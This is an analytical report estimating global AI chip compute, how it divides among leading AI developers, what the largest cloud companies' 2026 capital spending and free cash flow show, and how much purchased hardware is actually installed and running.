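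The 3.3 figure comes from a trend fitted to the compute sold each quarter, so both figures measure growth in new additions rather than in the accumulated stock. They differ mainly because they cover different periods. The longer period includes 2023, when quarterly sales grew about sixfold after the release of ChatGPT, so the lower figure is the better guide to recent growth. Growth may have slowed further, but the evidence isn't statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations.

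Even with 2.5-fold annual growth in sales, the ownership figures will soon be out of date. Of the roughly 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, more than 10 million were sold that year. If sales grew 2.5-fold again in 2026, they would reach at least 25 million that year, more than in all previous years combined.

TPUs are an example of how compute can grow without many more chips. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom's TPU shipments rose about 65% from the previous quarter to roughly 800,000 chips, and their computing power doubled to 2 million H100e, according to Epoch AI. The January data put the third quarter of 2025 at about 780,000 TPUs with 0.8 million H100e. If both estimates are right, Google and Broadcom's other TPU customers received about the same number of chips as a year earlier, with 2.5 times the computing power.

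Those other customers are new. Broadcom disclosed $21 billion of TPU orders from Anthropic and a plan to deliver one gigawatt of them in 2026, which Epoch AI converts to about 600,000 TPU v7 chips. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that the deployment was under way by Broadcom's latest earnings call. Assigning every TPU to Google was reasonable for 2025 but would overstate Google's holdings in 2026.

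### Step three: from owners to users

For OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent nearly all their chips, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates the total mainly from electrical power:

H100e = megawatts of IT power × H100e per megawatt

IT power is the electricity that servers and networking equipment can draw, excluding cooling and other building systems. OpenAI disclosed that it had 0.2 gigawatts available at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. An H100 needs about 1,450 watts, including its share of the server and network, so a megawatt supports about 690 of them. A megawatt of GB200s, the server version of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, provides about 1,210 H100e. If OpenAI's cloud providers bought the same mix of chips as Nvidia's other customers, OpenAI had an average of about 890 H100e per megawatt, or 1.74 million in total, at the end of 2025.

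The biggest risk is that OpenAI meant the power of whole buildings rather than IT power. This has a 10% chance in the model and would make the IT power lower by a factor of 1.1 to 1.7.

A second method starts from spending on rented computing. There are 8,760 hours in a year, so:

H100e = yearly spending rate ÷ (price per H100e-hour × 8,760)

OpenAI reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025, which gives an estimate of 1.64 million H100e at the end of the year, very close to the estimate from power. The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, when spending gives 506,000 H100e and power gives 384,000. Annual spending is hard to use here because it has to be converted into a year-end rate, and the company was growing fast during the year.

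The evidence on Anthropic is weaker. In a leaked memo to investors, OpenAI put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025. OpenAI had no obvious reason to overstate the figure, and it may not have known the true number. Epoch AI assumes that about half of this power went to Trainium2 chips, which provide less compute per megawatt than Nvidia's newest ones, and estimates Anthropic's total at 1.19 million H100e.

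Other evidence about Anthropic's computing capacity is mixed. Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2025, only 42% as much as OpenAI, although the memo put its power at about three-quarters of OpenAI's. Cheaper chips or rapid growth late in the year could explain the gap. However, two Amazon data centers thought to serve Anthropic held 500,000 to 700,000 H100e between them, and Anthropic also rented many TPUs and Nvidia chips elsewhere, so a total above a million H100e is plausible.

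Meta signed several deals to rent chips from cloud companies in late 2025, including a $14.2 billion contract with CoreWeave. In the first quarter of 2026, CoreWeave reported $2 billion of revenue, and only two customers, almost certainly Microsoft and OpenAI, each accounted for more than 10% of it. Meta must therefore have been paying CoreWeave less than $800 million a year at that point, about a third of the contract's full rate. So the model adds only about 90,000 rented H100e to Meta's total at the end of 2025.

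### How much the leading developers use

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), published on 9 September, gives these estimates for December 2025:

| Developer | Median H100e | 90% range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
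| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

OpenAI may have been slightly ahead of DeepMind, but the ranges overlap too much to say so with confidence. The figures for OpenAI and Anthropic aren't quite comparable. Cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon sell access to the developers' models on their own platforms. The Anthropic estimate includes the chips used for this, but the OpenAI estimate probably doesn't. Microsoft's use of OpenAI's models could add up to 25% to OpenAI's total.

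Four months earlier, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimated that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20% to 30% of the AI compute operating worldwide at the end of 2025. The share depends on how long chips take to install. If they start running three months after sale, about 16 million H100e were operating, but if they take six months, only 12 million were. The newer estimates are consistent with that range, since the three medians add up to 3.5 million H100e, which is 22% of the larger total and just under 30% of the smaller one.

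The May article put the share for all five developers at less than half. The September medians add up to 6.1 million, or 38% of the larger world total and about half of the smaller one. Nobody has a good breakdown of the rest, but smaller developers, freely downloadable models, image and video generation, and recommendation systems likely account for some of it.

As of December 2026, these numbers are a year old. OpenAI expected to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 now has about 1.1 million H100e, according to Epoch AI, which is more than SpaceXAI used in total at the end of 2025. But the amount of compute SpaceXAI owns no longer shows how much it uses, because it also rents out capacity, and Epoch AI now lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1. The September estimates also predate Anthropic's prospectus, so they rely on press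 reports for Anthropic's spending.

Tracking individual data centers may eventually make the estimates less dependent on financial records. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that its tracking covered 86 sites and about 44% of global AI compute by September 2026. This tracking can show how much compute exists and sometimes who rents it, but it's less useful when a company runs several kinds of AI in the same data center.

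### The division inside Google and Meta

Google and Meta own about a third of the world's AI compute between them, and their AI labs use only part of it. Since no sale records this internal use, the estimate for DeepMind depends on a formula in which two of the inputs are close to guesses:

DeepMind's H100e = Google's operating H100e × [*c* × *a* + (1 − *c*) × *b*]

Here *c* is the share of Google's AI compute that goes to its cloud business, *a* is DeepMind's share of that cloud compute, and *b* is DeepMind's share of the rest. The value of *c* is fairly well known. Google's finance chief put it at around half in 2025, with just over half planned for 2026. Epoch AI sets *a* at 35% and *b* at 57%, which gives DeepMind 46% of 3.42 million operating H100e, or 1.58 million.

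Google Cloud sells access to Gemini, DeepMind's family of models, as well as renting out chips, so some of its compute is counted as DeepMind's. The 35% share is an indirect estimate. Google's cloud half had up to 2 million H100e at the end of 2025. Anthropic probably sold more AI to businesses than Google did, and served all its customers with less than a million H100e, so Gemini's business customers probably needed less than half of Google's cloud compute.

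Three main pieces of evidence bear on the other half. Alphabet reported $16.8 billion of "Alphabet-level activities" in 2025, nearly as much as OpenAI's $19 billion research budget. This category is mostly shared AI research, but it also includes salaries, legal costs and philanthropy, so it is weak evidence about chips. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that about 40% of Google's compute went to training at DeepMind. On the other hand, Google has many other uses for AI chips, including advertising, maps, translation and self-driving cars.

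The SemiAnalysis figure would change the ranking. If 40% of Google's compute went to training and Gemini also used 35% of the half that went to cloud, DeepMind had at least 57% of Google's compute, before counting Google's consumer products. That would be nearly 2 million H100e, more than the median for OpenAI.

Meta splits its compute mainly between its AI lab and the recommendation systems that choose which posts and advertisements people see. These systems support an advertising business that brings in over $200 billion a year, so Meta has good reason to give them a lot of compute. In early 2025, Meta said that most of that year's capex would go to its core business, which includes both recommendation systems and spending unrelated to AI. Later that year it hired aggressively for the lab, and Mark Zuckerberg promised its researchers "industry-leading levels of compute." Outside analysts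 estimate that the lab and the recommendation systems each get about half. Epoch AI estimates the lab's share at 33% to 80%, a range it calls "pretty rough."

This uncertainty matters more than uncertainty about how many chips the companies have. In the comparison below, each part of the estimate varies in turn while the other stays at its median.

| Developer | If only the internal split varies | If only the operating chips vary |
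| --- | --- | --- |
| Google DeepMind | 1.1 to 2.3 million H100e | 1.2 to 2.1 million H100e |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs, owned chips only | 0.6 to 1.4 million H100e | 0.7 to 1.2 million H100e |

Better chip counts would narrow the estimates in the second column but not those in the first. Even with complete internal records, someone would still have to decide what counts as the lab's work. The DeepMind estimate, for example, includes the Gemini-written summaries in Google Search but excludes the systems that choose the advertisements beside them.

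## What does the capital spending of the largest cloud companies show?

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent over $210 billion on capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). That was also 84% of what they spent in all of 2024. Their plans for 2026 total $720 billion to $740 billion, compared with at least $640 billion in January.

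| Company | Q3 2026 capex | Change in a year | What the figure counts | 2026 guidance | 2027 guidance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | +118% | Cash purchases across the whole company, plus finance leases | About $220 billion, in cash | "Meaningfully more" |
| Google | $51.4 billion | +114% | Cash purchases of property and equipment | $195 to $205 billion | "Increase significantly" |
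| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | +30% | Assets received, including finance leases | About $170 billion | No amount given |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | +80% | Cash purchases plus principal payments on finance leases | $135 to $145 billion | No amount given |

Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend a trillion dollars in 2027. That would be a 35% to 39% increase from 2026, down from growth of roughly 70% a year since 2024.

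To meet their 2026 guidance, Google would have to spend $63 billion to $73 billion in the fourth quarter and Meta $49 billion to $59 billion, far more than either has spent in a quarter before. Amazon's guidance implies a fall. Fitzgerald puts the four companies' spending so far this year at over $515 billion. Subtracting Google and Meta leaves about $297 billion for Amazon and Microsoft, which together plan to spend $390 billion over the full year. Microsoft expects to spend more than $50 billion of the remaining $93 billion or so, which would leave roughly $43 billion for Amazon, little more than half its third-quarter total. Either Amazon will exceed its forecast or it made unusually large payments in the third quarter.

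### Why the four figures aren't comparable

Finance leases are a large part of why companies' capex figures are hard to compare. A finance lease is much like buying an asset on credit, because the company uses the asset for most of its life and pays in installments. Suppose each company leases a $10 billion data center this way and repays $600 million of principal in the first year. Microsoft would report $10 billion of capex when the lease starts. Meta would report $600 million over the year, because its definition of capex includes principal payments, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Reports Offline AI Gains* (2026). A company that counts only cash purchases would report no capex from the lease.

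Sources give at least two totals for Amazon's capital spending in the same quarter. Fitzgerald's $78.7 billion includes finance leases, while 鲍 (2026), in *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*, a Chinese account of the earnings call, gives $75.9 billion. Lease repayments probably explain only a small part of the difference, because Amazon repaid just $468 million of finance-lease principal in the first quarter (Amazon, 2026). The lower figure may also be net of proceeds from asset sales and incentives, which Amazon subtracts when it calculates free cash flow. With the lower figure, the four companies' total is $207 billion.

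Companies also differ in when they count a purchase. Microsoft counts equipment when it arrives but may pay for it later. According to 财联社's *微软，业绩全面超预期* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, Microsoft said its cash purchases grew faster than its 30% headline rate, partly because of this delay and partly because finance leases made up a smaller share of the total. Comparing Microsoft's 30% with Google's 114% therefore exaggerates the difference. Microsoft's total was also lower than analysts expected, partly because other companies delivered capacity late, according to its finance chief, Amy Hood.

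None of the four figures includes operating leases. In its *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements* for 2025, Amazon listed $19.9 billion of assets acquired through these leases, up from $15.4 billion in 2024, though they can cover warehouses and offices as well as data centers. Capex also excludes some joint-venture projects, such as the data centers in Louisiana and Texas that Meta will lease and owns 20% of.

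Google now sells complete TPU systems to other companies. It counts the hardware it builds for sale as inventory, so its capex covers only the hardware it keeps. Its inventory grew from $2.4 billion at the end of 2025 to $13.3 billion at the end of September, according to *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026). Google didn't explain the increase in its earnings release, but on the earnings call it linked its inventory spending to TPU sales. Adding the $3.2 billion that went into inventory in the third quarter would raise Google's capex by 6%. Including inventory makes sense when estimating how much hardware Google pays for, but not how much computing it will own.

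### Amazon's cloud share

Amazon's spending is the hardest of the four to interpret because the company also runs shops, warehouses and a delivery network. Its $220 billion plan includes robots, semiconductors and satellites (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*), so the total alone doesn't show how much goes to its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS).

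Fitzgerald puts AWS's third-quarter capital spending at $51.1 billion. That is 65% of the $78.7 billion Amazon total in the same article and 67% of the $75.9 billion cash figure, not over 73% as Fitzgerald says.

Amazon's segment accounts, which opencapital.sh republishes, have matching figures for earlier periods. They list the property that each part of the company added:

| Period | AWS | Retail segments (North America and International) | AWS share |
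| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2025 | $96.5 billion | $43.5 billion | 69% |
| First quarter of 2026 | $41.5 billion | $12.9 billion | 76% |

These additions came to $140 billion in 2025, while D'Innocenzio gives Amazon's capital spending for the year as $128 billion. The two measures differ, probably because additions include some leased property, as well as equipment that Amazon had received but not yet paid for.

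The same mismatch may explain the 73%. AWS's capex rose 18% from the second quarter to the third, while Amazon's total rose 44%, which could happen if Amazon was paying for equipment that had arrived earlier. If Amazon added a total of about $70 billion of property in the third quarter, AWS's share would be 73%. Without knowing that total, about two-thirds is the safer estimate of AWS's share.

The accounts also conflict on AWS's growth. Fitzgerald reports an increase of 102% in a year, but opencapital.sh lists $28.3 billion for the third quarter of 2025, which would make the increase 81%.

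Even a precise figure for AWS's share of Amazon's capital spending wouldn't measure AI spending, because AWS also runs websites and databases that have nothing to do with AI. Amazon says in *SEGMENT INFORMATION* that it divides its technology infrastructure among segments by usage, so the servers behind its shopping site count toward retail.

### What the money buys

About 65% of Google's third-quarter spending on technical infrastructure went to servers and networking equipment, and 35% went to data centers. Technical infrastructure made up the "vast majority" of its capital spending, but not all of it, so servers and networking cost at most $33.4 billion and data centers at most $18 billion.

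About 75% of Microsoft's capex went to short-lived assets. A year earlier, the share was half. *微软最新财报出炉* (陆, 2026) quotes Hood as saying that these assets are mainly processors, including graphics chips, and that the amount spent reflects higher memory and storage costs.

Microsoft's shift toward short-lived assets matters more than the 30% growth in its total capex. Its spending on these assets rose from about $17 billion to $34 billion, while its other capital spending fell by about a third, to $11 billion. Microsoft therefore spent about as much on short-lived equipment as Google spent on servers and networking, even though Microsoft's total capex was $6 billion lower. Because memory became more expensive, Microsoft's computing power probably grew by less than its spending on servers.

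Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said that the company installs an AI chip about every 14 seconds. At that rate, it would install about 570,000 in a quarter. If all of them were Nvidia B300s at Epoch AI's estimated price of $43,000, they would cost $24 billion, less than half of AWS's capex. Amazon's own Trainium chips cost far less, although Nvidia's newest chips may cost more. Much of the capex must therefore go to other things, such as networking, ordinary processors, buildings, or chips that Amazon has yet to install.

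Nvidia's results also support this. Its hyperscale revenue in the quarter to 25 October was $60.1 billion, only 29% of the four companies' capex, even though that revenue may include sales to other large cloud companies. The percentage is approximate because Nvidia's quarter differs from theirs by almost four weeks.

### How useful lives change profit

Google says its servers and networking equipment generally have useful lives of six years, and its data centers seven to 40 years. The mix of purchases therefore affects how quickly capital spending becomes depreciation expense. Suppose a company spends $100 million, half on servers that last six years and half on buildings that last 20. Depreciation is then $10.8 million a year. If the company instead spends 75% on servers, the share Microsoft now spends on short-lived assets, depreciation is $13.8 million a year.

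The choice of useful life can matter just as much. The table compares a six-year life with a hypothetical four-year one for the $33.4 billion that Google spent on servers and networking in the third quarter. It assumes equal yearly charges and no resale value.

| Year of use | Yearly depreciation, six-year life | Yearly depreciation, four-year life | Effect of the shorter life on yearly profit before tax |
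| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 to 4 | $5.6 billion | $8.4 billion | $2.8 billion lower |
| 5 and 6 | $5.6 billion | None | $5.6 billion higher |

Total depreciation is $33.4 billion either way, and the choice affects only the timing of the reduction in profit. But a company that buys more servers each year always has many that are only a few years old, so a shorter life would keep reducing its profit for as long as it grew quickly. If Google bought this many servers every quarter for a year, a four-year life would lower its yearly profit by $11 billion once they were all running, or about 7% of its annualized third-quarter operating income.

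A company can also change its estimate later. If Google first assumed these servers would last six years, then decided after two years that they would last only four in total, it would have $22.3 billion left to depreciate over the next two years. Its yearly charge would double from $5.6 billion to $11.1 billion without any new purchases.

A six-year life is reasonable only if old chips still earn more than they cost to run once much better ones are available. For now, shortages favor a longer life, because customers who can't get new chips will rent older ones. Hood told analysts that Microsoft still has "demand that exceeds supply." But servers bought in 2026 would have to remain useful until 2032, and nobody knows what the market will look like then.

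Depreciation also lags far behind capex. Google's was $8.4 billion in the third quarter, up 49% in a year, while its capex grew 114%. With servers depreciated over six years and buildings over 20, the third quarter's purchases alone would eventually add about $1.6 billion to depreciation each quarter, an increase of almost a fifth before subtracting older equipment that reaches the end of its life. Depreciation will therefore subtract more from Google's profit even if its capex stops growing.

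### Free cash flow

Free cash flow is a better guide than profit to how much of the buildout the companies can fund themselves. It subtracts the full cost of equipment when the company pays for it, so useful lives have no direct effect on it. The four companies' combined free cash flow over the past twelve months was $62.4 billion, down 70% from a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald. In the third quarter it was negative for Amazon, Google and Meta, while Microsoft's remained positive.

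Amazon has the largest shortfall. In its third-quarter release, Amazon (2026) reported free cash flow of minus $42.4 billion over twelve months, compared with plus $14.8 billion a year earlier. Its operations brought in $168.3 billion in cash, up 29%, but its net purchases of property and equipment rose by $94.8 billion. Only three months earlier, the twelve-month free cash flow was minus $7.6 billion, according to Amazon's *Net sales increased 20% year-over-year* (2026).

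Google's free cash flow was minus $9.1 billion in a single quarter but positive over twelve months, at $19.7 billion, so comparing the $9.1 billion with Amazon's $42.4 billion would be misleading. Google's capex was 40% of its revenue in the third quarter, up from 23% a year earlier, and exceeded the operating income of the division that includes Search and YouTube by $12 billion.

The increase in capex alone was enough to make Google's free cash flow negative. If operations had brought in $48.4 billion, as they did a year earlier, free cash flow would still have been minus $3 billion. The rest of the shortfall came from lower cash from operations, which fell 13% to $42.3 billion even though operating income rose 30%. The TPU inventory, unpaid customer bills and a European Commission fine were part of the reason for that fall.

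The case is less clear for Meta, whose free cash flow was minus $2.1 billion. *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026) attributes the pressure on its profit and cash to legal settlements as well as AI spending. Meta recorded a $9.9 billion charge for a settlement with state attorneys general, according to *Meta 2026 财年第三财季归母净利润 98.6 亿美元* (杨, 2026). A company can record a legal charge long before paying it, but if Meta paid more than $2.1 billion of this one in cash during the quarter, its free cash flow would have been positive without the settlement.

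Microsoft's position is stronger, but its use of finance leases may exaggerate the difference, since a company that leases a data center avoids paying the full price up front. Microsoft still returned $10.2 billion to shareholders in the quarter through dividends and share repurchases, according to its *FY27 Q1* release.

Negative free cash flow shows that Amazon, Google and Meta now need savings, lenders or shareholders to cover part of their spending. If they keep raising capex faster than their operating cash flow grows, the pace of the buildout will increasingly depend on how willing others are to fund it. Negative free cash flow does not mean that AI is losing money, though. Amazon had its highest operating margin ever, 13.9%, in the same quarter, and AWS's operating income rose from $11.4 billion to $17.8 billion. But most of the equipment Amazon has just bought has yet to reduce its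 profit through depreciation, so today's margins don't prove that the investment will pay off.

### Who will use the computing?

A company's capital spending doesn't show whether its new servers will serve cloud customers, run its existing products or train its own models. The accounts record a server the same way in each case, and the company can move it between uses without buying anything.

Amazon's third-quarter release lists new AWS agreements with OpenAI and Meta. Some of Amazon's capex may therefore support another developer's models, and Meta may be using more computing than its capex suggests. Amazon could also use the same server for OpenAI's customers one month and to train one of its own models the next.

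AWS's revenue grew 39% in a year, Microsoft's Azure revenue grew 48%, and Google Cloud's doubled to $31 billion (Gerut, 2026, *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*). With growth this fast, customer demand probably accounts for much of the new capacity. The exact share can't be calculated from cloud revenue, though, because that revenue also includes ordinary computing and, at Google, sales of TPU systems. It also comes from servers already running, while this quarter's capex pays partly for buildings that may not open for years.

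Google plans to give its cloud business just over half of its AI compute in 2026. This is the most useful breakdown, but applying that share to capital spending would be a guess, because the cloud business may need a different mix of servers and buildings from the rest of Google.

Meta got 99% of its revenue from apps such as Facebook and Instagram, so its spending has to pay off mainly through those apps or through new products. Higher spending may go toward running AI models rather than training them. On its earnings call, Meta described Muse, its new AI agent, as "very compute-intensive to run" and said it expected to make the agent more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. If Muse attracts users faster than its costs fall, Meta could need many more servers even without training a larger model.

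## Are the chips that were bought installed and running?

A vendor can count a chip as sold months before it runs anything. At the end of 2025, roughly 20% to 40% of the AI computing power sold up to then was probably not yet running. The writer Ed Zitron thinks that the idle share is much larger and that speculation explains most of the growth in chip sales.

### From shipment to first depreciation

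Suppose Nvidia sells a B300 chip to a server maker, which builds it into a rack for Microsoft.

| Step | Where it appears in the accounts | Time to the next step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia delivers the chip | Nvidia's revenue and the server maker's inventory | Not published |
| Microsoft receives the rack | Microsoft's capex and construction in progress | Not published, but falling |
| The rack is ready for use | Property in service | None, as depreciation starts |
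| Microsoft reports the quarter | Depreciation expense, plus revenue if a customer has used the chip | |

Construction in progress is the cost of assets that a company has recorded but not yet put into service. The company doesn't depreciate these assets yet, so they haven't reduced its profit. Depreciation starts when a rack of chips is ready to use, even if nobody uses it.

Microsoft calls the time between a rack's arrival and its first use "dock-to-live" time. This fell by about 20% in its largest regions in the third quarter of 2026 for new GB300s, the server version of the B300, according to AlphaSense's *Microsoft Corp Earnings*, a summary of the company's earnings call. The summary gives no starting figure, so the current wait is unclear. Epoch AI uses a working range of three to six months for the full time from sale to operation.

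Buildings take far longer. A data center can take more than four years from land purchase to completion, according to Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*. Microsoft's *Powering the next wave of AI* (2026) describes a two-gigawatt campus in Pecos, Texas, as an investment over five to seven years.

Chips can sit unused when a building is finished late. In March 2025, the developer of a New Jersey site for the neocloud Nebius planned to deliver the first 50 megawatts in four months. Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate from satellite images that it took 10 or 11 months, which they still consider very fast. Suppliers delivered some equipment late, and fitting the power and cooling systems took much longer than putting up the shell. If Nebius had timed its chip deliveries to the original plan, the chips would have sat unused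 for about half a year. Gamble points out in *Stop talking just about GPUs* that computing hardware is one of the last things to go into a data center. A buyer who expects a delay can therefore ask for later delivery, but may prefer to take the chips early when they are scarce.

### Zitron's case

Zitron (2026), in *Where're All The AI Chips?*, argues that Nvidia's revenue growth comes almost entirely from "speculative purchases by hyperscalers and neoclouds that take years to install." If so, Nvidia's sales would be a poor guide to both demand and available computing power, and they could fall sharply once buyers stopped stockpiling.

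The argument that many purchased chips are not installed rests on large construction-in-progress balances and two reports about Microsoft. In August 2026, the Guardian and Zitron reported that Microsoft had about 2.2 million AI chips. In September, Bloomberg reported that only about 2 of Microsoft's 12 gigawatts of data-center capacity were centered on AI chips. Zitron concludes that most of Microsoft's AI chips are in storage, and cites a remark by Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as support.

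In October 2025, Nadella said, as quoted by Tunguz, that "you may actually have" chips "sitting in inventory that I can't plug in," because too few buildings were ready for them. He was describing a real bottleneck, but the remark is weaker evidence than it looks because he gave no number and it was almost a year old when Zitron used it.

### Why construction in progress is always large

A construction-in-progress balance can be large without including any chips. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) estimates that a 200-megawatt AI campus costs about $8.2 billion, two-thirds of it for computing equipment and one-third for property and power. During construction of the building, the owner might have $2.7 billion in construction in progress and no servers. Once the servers arrive, the balance could rise by $5.5 billion for a few months. The total alone doesn't show whether a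 building is half-built or full of servers and waiting for a power connection.

The balance also rises when a company buys more. If a company buys $10 billion of servers each quarter and takes two quarters to install them, it has $20 billion of uninstalled servers at any time. If it doubles its purchases, the balance will rise to $40 billion even though installation takes no longer than before.

The same reasoning gives a rough estimate of the idle share worldwide. If sales of computing power grow steadily at Epoch AI's estimate of 2.5-fold a year and every chip waits equally long, then:

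share not yet running = 1 − 2.5^(−wait in years)

| Wait between sale and operation | Share of all computing power sold that isn't running |
| --- | --- |
| 3 months | 20% |
| 6 months | 37% |
| 9 months | 50% |
| 12 months | 60% |
| 24 months | 84% |

So a six-month wait would leave more than a third of all AI computing power idle even if nobody bought chips speculatively. Some of those chips would be with server makers still building the racks, rather than in warehouses.

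Zitron's claim of "years" is much harder to reconcile with the evidence. A two-year wait would mean that only about 3 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were running. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI alone were using 3.5 million, according to Epoch AI's median estimates. These estimates don't assume anything about how quickly buyers install chips.

An average wait of nine months is harder to rule out, and it would leave half of all computing power idle. The idle share is still likely to be 20% to 40%, because the average would reach nine months only if many sites had long delays. Individual companies could be well outside that range.

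### Microsoft's 2.2 million chips

Microsoft doesn't publish how many AI chips it has, and it rejected the Guardian's estimates as inaccurate and based on incorrect assumptions, according to eWEEK's *Microsoft AI Power Bottleneck Raises Risks for Azure Growth* (2026). The Guardian's figure came from internal documents and covered chips installed by mid-2026. Even if it's right, it doesn't show that most of the chips are in storage.

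Measuring the share of Microsoft's chips that are idle requires comparing the number installed with the number it bought. Epoch AI's estimates of Microsoft's share imply that it got about 1.5 million of the 7 million Hopper and Blackwell chips Nvidia had sold outside China by October 2025. It would have received roughly 800,000 more by the end of June 2026, assuming it kept the same share, chips cost $43,000 each and 80% of Nvidia's data-center revenue came from computing hardware. The total is 2.3 million, barely more than the Guardian's count.

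That comparison is too favorable to Microsoft, because the 2.2 million probably include many older chips. Zitron values the fleet at around $50 billion, or about $23,000 per chip, which is less than the $25,000 that Epoch AI assumes for an H100. He says the chips are mostly H100s and H200s. If half of them cost $25,000 each, the remaining $22.5 billion would buy at most about 520,000 Blackwells at $43,000 each, compared with the nearly 1.5 million that Microsoft had bought on the assumptions above.

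Almost a million of Microsoft's newest chips may therefore be missing from the count. If all of them were idle, about 30% of its chips but roughly half of its computing power would be unused, since a Blackwell does the work of about 2.5 H100s. This is close to a worst case, because some of the missing chips may well be running. The estimate also depends on a disputed count, a rough valuation and outside estimates of Microsoft's purchases.

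The most obvious place to look for the missing chips is data centers reserved for OpenAI. When the Guardian article came out, Zitron couldn't establish whether OpenAI had a separate allocation that the documents left out. He describes Microsoft's Fairwater sites, among its largest, as dedicated to OpenAI, so a count that excluded them would miss many of the newest chips.

Capacity that Microsoft rents may be missing too. Tom's Hardware reported a $19.4 billion deal that gives Microsoft's internal teams about 100,000 GB300 chips in Nebius data centers. Windows Report's *UK's Nscale to Supply Microsoft with 200,000 NVIDIA GB300 GPUs* describes a deal with Nscale for about 200,000 more, with deliveries starting in 2026. Together, the two deals would provide as much computing power as about 760,000 H100s, though much of it may not have been running by mid-2026. These chips wouldn't explain the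 gap in Microsoft's own purchases, because the neoclouds bought them, but they let Microsoft use more computing power than it owns.

Zitron also puts the power capacity behind the fleet at 1.993 gigawatts, close to Bloomberg's 2 gigawatts. That works out to 906 watts per chip, well below the 1,450 watts that Epoch AI allows for an H100. At 1,450 watts each, 2.2 million chips would need about 3.2 gigawatts. Either the fleet includes many older chips that use less power, or Zitron's figure covers only part of the equipment and so doesn't measure the same thing as Bloomberg's.

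### Two of twelve gigawatts

Zitron has a stronger case that Microsoft's capacity announcements make its AI buildout look larger than it is. Nadella said in September 2025 that Microsoft had added 2 gigawatts in a year. The company then added nearly 1 gigawatt in the last three months of 2025, according to RBN Energy, and another in the second quarter of 2026, according to eWEEK. These additions total about 4 gigawatts, twice the AI capacity that Bloomberg reported for the whole company. At least half of the new capacity was therefore for ordinary servers, not yet filled with chips, or outside Bloomberg's definition of AI capacity.

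None of these explanations requires a warehouse full of AI chips. Ordinary cloud computing needs a lot of power, and AI agents also use conventional processors. If Microsoft had empty buildings with power, it would be short of chips rather than places to put them. The Guardian, in the article Zitron links to, asked whether a chip shortage was holding back Microsoft's plans. A company could have unused chips in one region and spare power in another, but the 2-gigawatt figure doesn't show that Microsoft does.

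### Late deliveries from other companies

Fitzgerald reports that in October 2026, Microsoft cut its capex forecast for the year from $175 billion to $170 billion because of late "third party capacity deliveries." 金融界's *部分GPU算力合同延期，微软下调2026年资本开支预期至1700亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report, says some contracts for AI computing had slipped to the first half of 2027. A supplier's delay can lower Microsoft's own capex if the contract includes a finance lease, and some of these contracts probably do.

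Microsoft had already cut the forecast from $190 billion in July for an accounting reason. According to 陆 (2026), in *微软下调全年资本支出预期，投资Anthropic获益32亿美元*, it expected more of its future data-center leases to be operating leases, which its capex excludes. The forecast fell by $20 billion in three months, and neither explanation involves Microsoft buying fewer chips for its own data centers.

The October delay gives Zitron's argument some support. A neocloud may already have bought the chips for a contract that is running late, and Nvidia would then have recorded the sale even though nobody is using them. The neocloud IREN also moved its target of more than $4 billion in annualized AI cloud revenue into 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Reports $45.2 Billion in Capital Spending and Delayed Capacity Deliveries* (2026). The share of chips sitting idle may well be higher at neoclouds than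 at hyperscalers.

Microsoft has an incentive to blame its suppliers, but its other plans don't suggest weak demand. AlphaSense reports that the company expects its spending to speed up in the first half of 2027 as the late capacity arrives and it invests more in processors. The cut was also less than 3% of its forecast.

### Finished data centers and unmet demand

Large AI sites are getting finished. *Datacenters 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026) points to sites in Texas (Abilene), Indiana and Georgia that developers have already used to build leading models. It also counts more than 24 gigawatts of capacity in advanced construction for delivery in 2027, most of it over halfway done. Microsoft's first Fairwater facility in Wisconsin became fully operational in June 2026, according to eWEEK, although the one next to it isn't due until 2028.

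Delays haven't changed the near-term outlook much. Over the six months to June 2026, Knuhtsen and colleagues changed their year-end forecast for data centers that hyperscalers build themselves in North America by only about 1%, and their forecast for leased ones by less than 5%. They still found serious delays at individual sites. For example, they expect an Oracle campus in New Mexico to open in 2029, while Oracle was promising the first half of 2027. SemiAnalysis, where they work, sells its data-center tracking to investors, and Zitron sells a newsletter critical of the AI boom, so both have a commercial interest here. SemiAnalysis has the stronger case because it tracks named sites using satellite images and permits.

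Customers also want more computing than the companies can supply. In July, Microsoft was giving chips to its own Copilot products ahead of Azure customers, according to *Nadella sets a condition for the AI boom on CNN* (Stanciuc, 2026). Axios' *AI's compute wars* reported that Anthropic's paying customers were running into usage limits and outages. Azure's growth rose from 43% in the second quarter to 48% in the third, and Microsoft said it had quickly turned new capacity into revenue.

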